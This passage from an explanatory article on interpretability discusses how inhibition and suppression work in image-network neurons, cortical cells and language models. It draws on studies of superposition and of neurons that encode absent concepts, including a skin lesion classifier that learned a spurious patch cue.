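| Image | Positive contributions | Negative contributions | Output after the ReLU | Output without the negative contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly inhibiting | 0 | −9 | 0 | 0 |
| Exciting and inhibiting | 8 | −9 | 0 | 8 |

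Inhibition doesn't change the output for the first image, but for the second it prevents a false response, such as a banana neuron responding to a picture of a duck's yellow bill.

Even such an image can wrongly suggest that two concepts are related. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to output the absolute values of six numbers. With 12 hidden neurons, each number affected only its own output. With fewer, the numbers had to share neurons, and each input also sent positive and negative contributions to the wrong outputs, where they cancelled. This inhibition only removes interference from superposition, so it does not show that the two concepts are related.

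How far the objection about discarded values applies depends on the architecture:

- **ReLU neurons:** it applies in full.
- **Plain GELU and SiLU neurons:** it applies almost in full to strongly negative pre-activations, which give outputs near zero, but not to mildly negative ones.
- **Gated neurons:** it does not apply to the linear branch while the gate is open. It applies to strongly negative gate pre-activations in much the same way as to plain neurons.
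- **Residual-stream entries and final output scores:** it does not apply, because no activation function cuts off their negative values.

The objection also doesn't apply to cells with a high baseline until their firing rate reaches zero. The low end can be meaningful even if its pairing with the high end seems arbitrary. In V4, too, the two ends seem unrelated, yet each has a theme that can be put into words. Gondur and colleagues found that human participants relied on the suppressing images to predict what V4 cells respond to, but not what neurons in an image network respond to.

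### Neurons activated by absent concepts

A ReLU neuron can still use inhibition to respond to something missing from an image. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation:

activation with the concept < activation without it

The neuron needs a negative weight from an earlier neuron that detects the concept. It also needs a source of positive input, such as a second concept or a bias, or it would never become active. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2A − 3B), where A and B are 1 if a concept is present and 0 if not. Its output is 2 if A occurs alone and 0 in the other three cases, so it responds to "A without B".

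Standard methods for explaining image networks find A, the concept that excites a neuron, but miss B, the concept that suppresses it. These methods highlight the parts of an image that contributed to a high activation, or collect the images that excite the neuron most, and neither reveals B because B is absent from those images. Hesse and colleagues also calculate the contributions to a class's score, such as the score for a dog breed, on images of other classes, where a suppressing concept appears with a negative contribution. In addition, they search for the image patches that give a neuron its lowest pre-activation.

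They first tested this on a hand-built network that detects motion, then on a small network that had learned to tell images with a green pixel from images without one. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight from a detector of other colours and a negative weight from the detector of green, as in the construction above. Other colours also suppressed the output for "green pixel", although they didn't indicate whether a green pixel was present, so a network can learn a suppressing response that carries no useful information.

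For larger networks, they took the 100 images that most excited each neuron and pasted a 48 × 48 pixel patch into a random corner of each image. The table gives the average activation over the neurons in the last layer before classification. VGG19 and ResNet-50 use ReLU, while ViT-B/16 is an image transformer.

| Network | No patch | Least exciting patch | Random patch | Most exciting patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
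| VGG19 | 2.98 | 0.94 | 2.68 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.24 | −0.18 | −0.17 |

The least exciting patches cover less than 5% of a standard 224 × 224 pixel image, but they removed 68% of the activation in VGG19 and 83% in ResNet-50. Some drop is unsurprising, since these are the patches that gave each neuron its lowest values. The evidence for ViT-B/16 is weaker, because even the most exciting patches lowered its activations.

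This partly answers Hamblin and colleagues. A ReLU discards how far below zero a patch drives a neuron, but the same patch can cancel excitation from the rest of the image. Researchers can therefore use the least exciting images to identify features that inhibit a neuron, provided they then test those features in images that excite it.

Hesse and colleagues also found that the suppressing patches often came from classes related to the one a neuron helped to recognise. One neuron responded to features of border collies and was suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another breed of dog. Differences in how neurons were selected may explain the apparent conflict with the arbitrary pairings in InceptionV1. Hamblin and colleagues showed random neurons, whereas Hesse's team chose neurons that were important for a particular class. Ruling out similar classes is most useful in those neurons. Hesse's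 team published three illustrative examples and did not report how many neurons follow the pattern.

The strongest evidence that a network uses the absence of a feature comes from a skin lesion classifier. Hesse and colleagues trained it on images in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it and no malignant one did. An existing correction penalises the network during training if the patch contributes to the score for "benign". Hesse and colleagues added a penalty for any contribution to the score for "malignant". The table shows accuracy on new images.

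| Correction | Malignant, with patch | Benign, without patch | Average when no image has a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4% | 51% |
| Score for "benign" only | 17% | 66% | 77% |
| Both scores | 43% | 74% | 81% |

With only the usual correction, the network still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Penalising both scores raised its accuracy on images without patches to that of a network trained on unbiased images, but it still misclassified most malignant lesions that had a patch.

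### What carries over to language models

Suppression below a baseline can act on later cells much as a negative activation acts on later layers. If a cell's output has a weight w, its contribution to the next cell is

w × rate = w × baseline + w × (rate − baseline)

The first term is constant, so the next cell can adjust to it. A fall from 20 spikes per second to 5 then has the same effect as an activation of −15. The cell's firing rate can fall by no more than its baseline, whereas a gated neuron with an open gate has no such limit. A plain GELU neuron is more like a cell with a low baseline, because its output can fall only to −0.17.

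The equivalent of suppression in a language model is therefore an activation that is low for that neuron, as in Wilam's method, but not necessarily negative. Language models have no neutral input equivalent to a grey screen, so researchers would have to choose a baseline, such as the neuron's average activation over a large sample of text.

The idea of encoding an absence carries over to plain neurons but not directly to gated ones. If adding a concept lowers a gated neuron's activation from 5 to 1, relabelling the neuron's sign turns this into a rise from −5 to −1, and the neuron no longer encodes an absence by that definition. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity for activation functions that are symmetric about zero. For gated neurons, it would be clearer to ask whether adding the concept weakens the neuron's contribution to the residual stream or reverses its direction.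 Researchers could test this by adding the concept to texts that already activate the neuron strongly, as they did with image patches.

Testing whether neurons share features would also require a different method in a gated model. Whether a text counts as exciting or suppressing a neuron is arbitrary there, so some texts would excite one neuron and suppress another even if the two neurons did the same thing. Researchers could instead check whether the same pairs of concepts recur at opposite ends of many neurons' activation ranges, which does not depend on which end is called exciting.

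The cortical studies provide good evidence that some images suppress cells below their baseline and that, in V4, people can name what causes the suppression. They do not show that the brain uses this suppression. Testing that would require holding cells at their baseline when an image would normally suppress them, and measuring whether the animal becomes worse at recognising what it sees.
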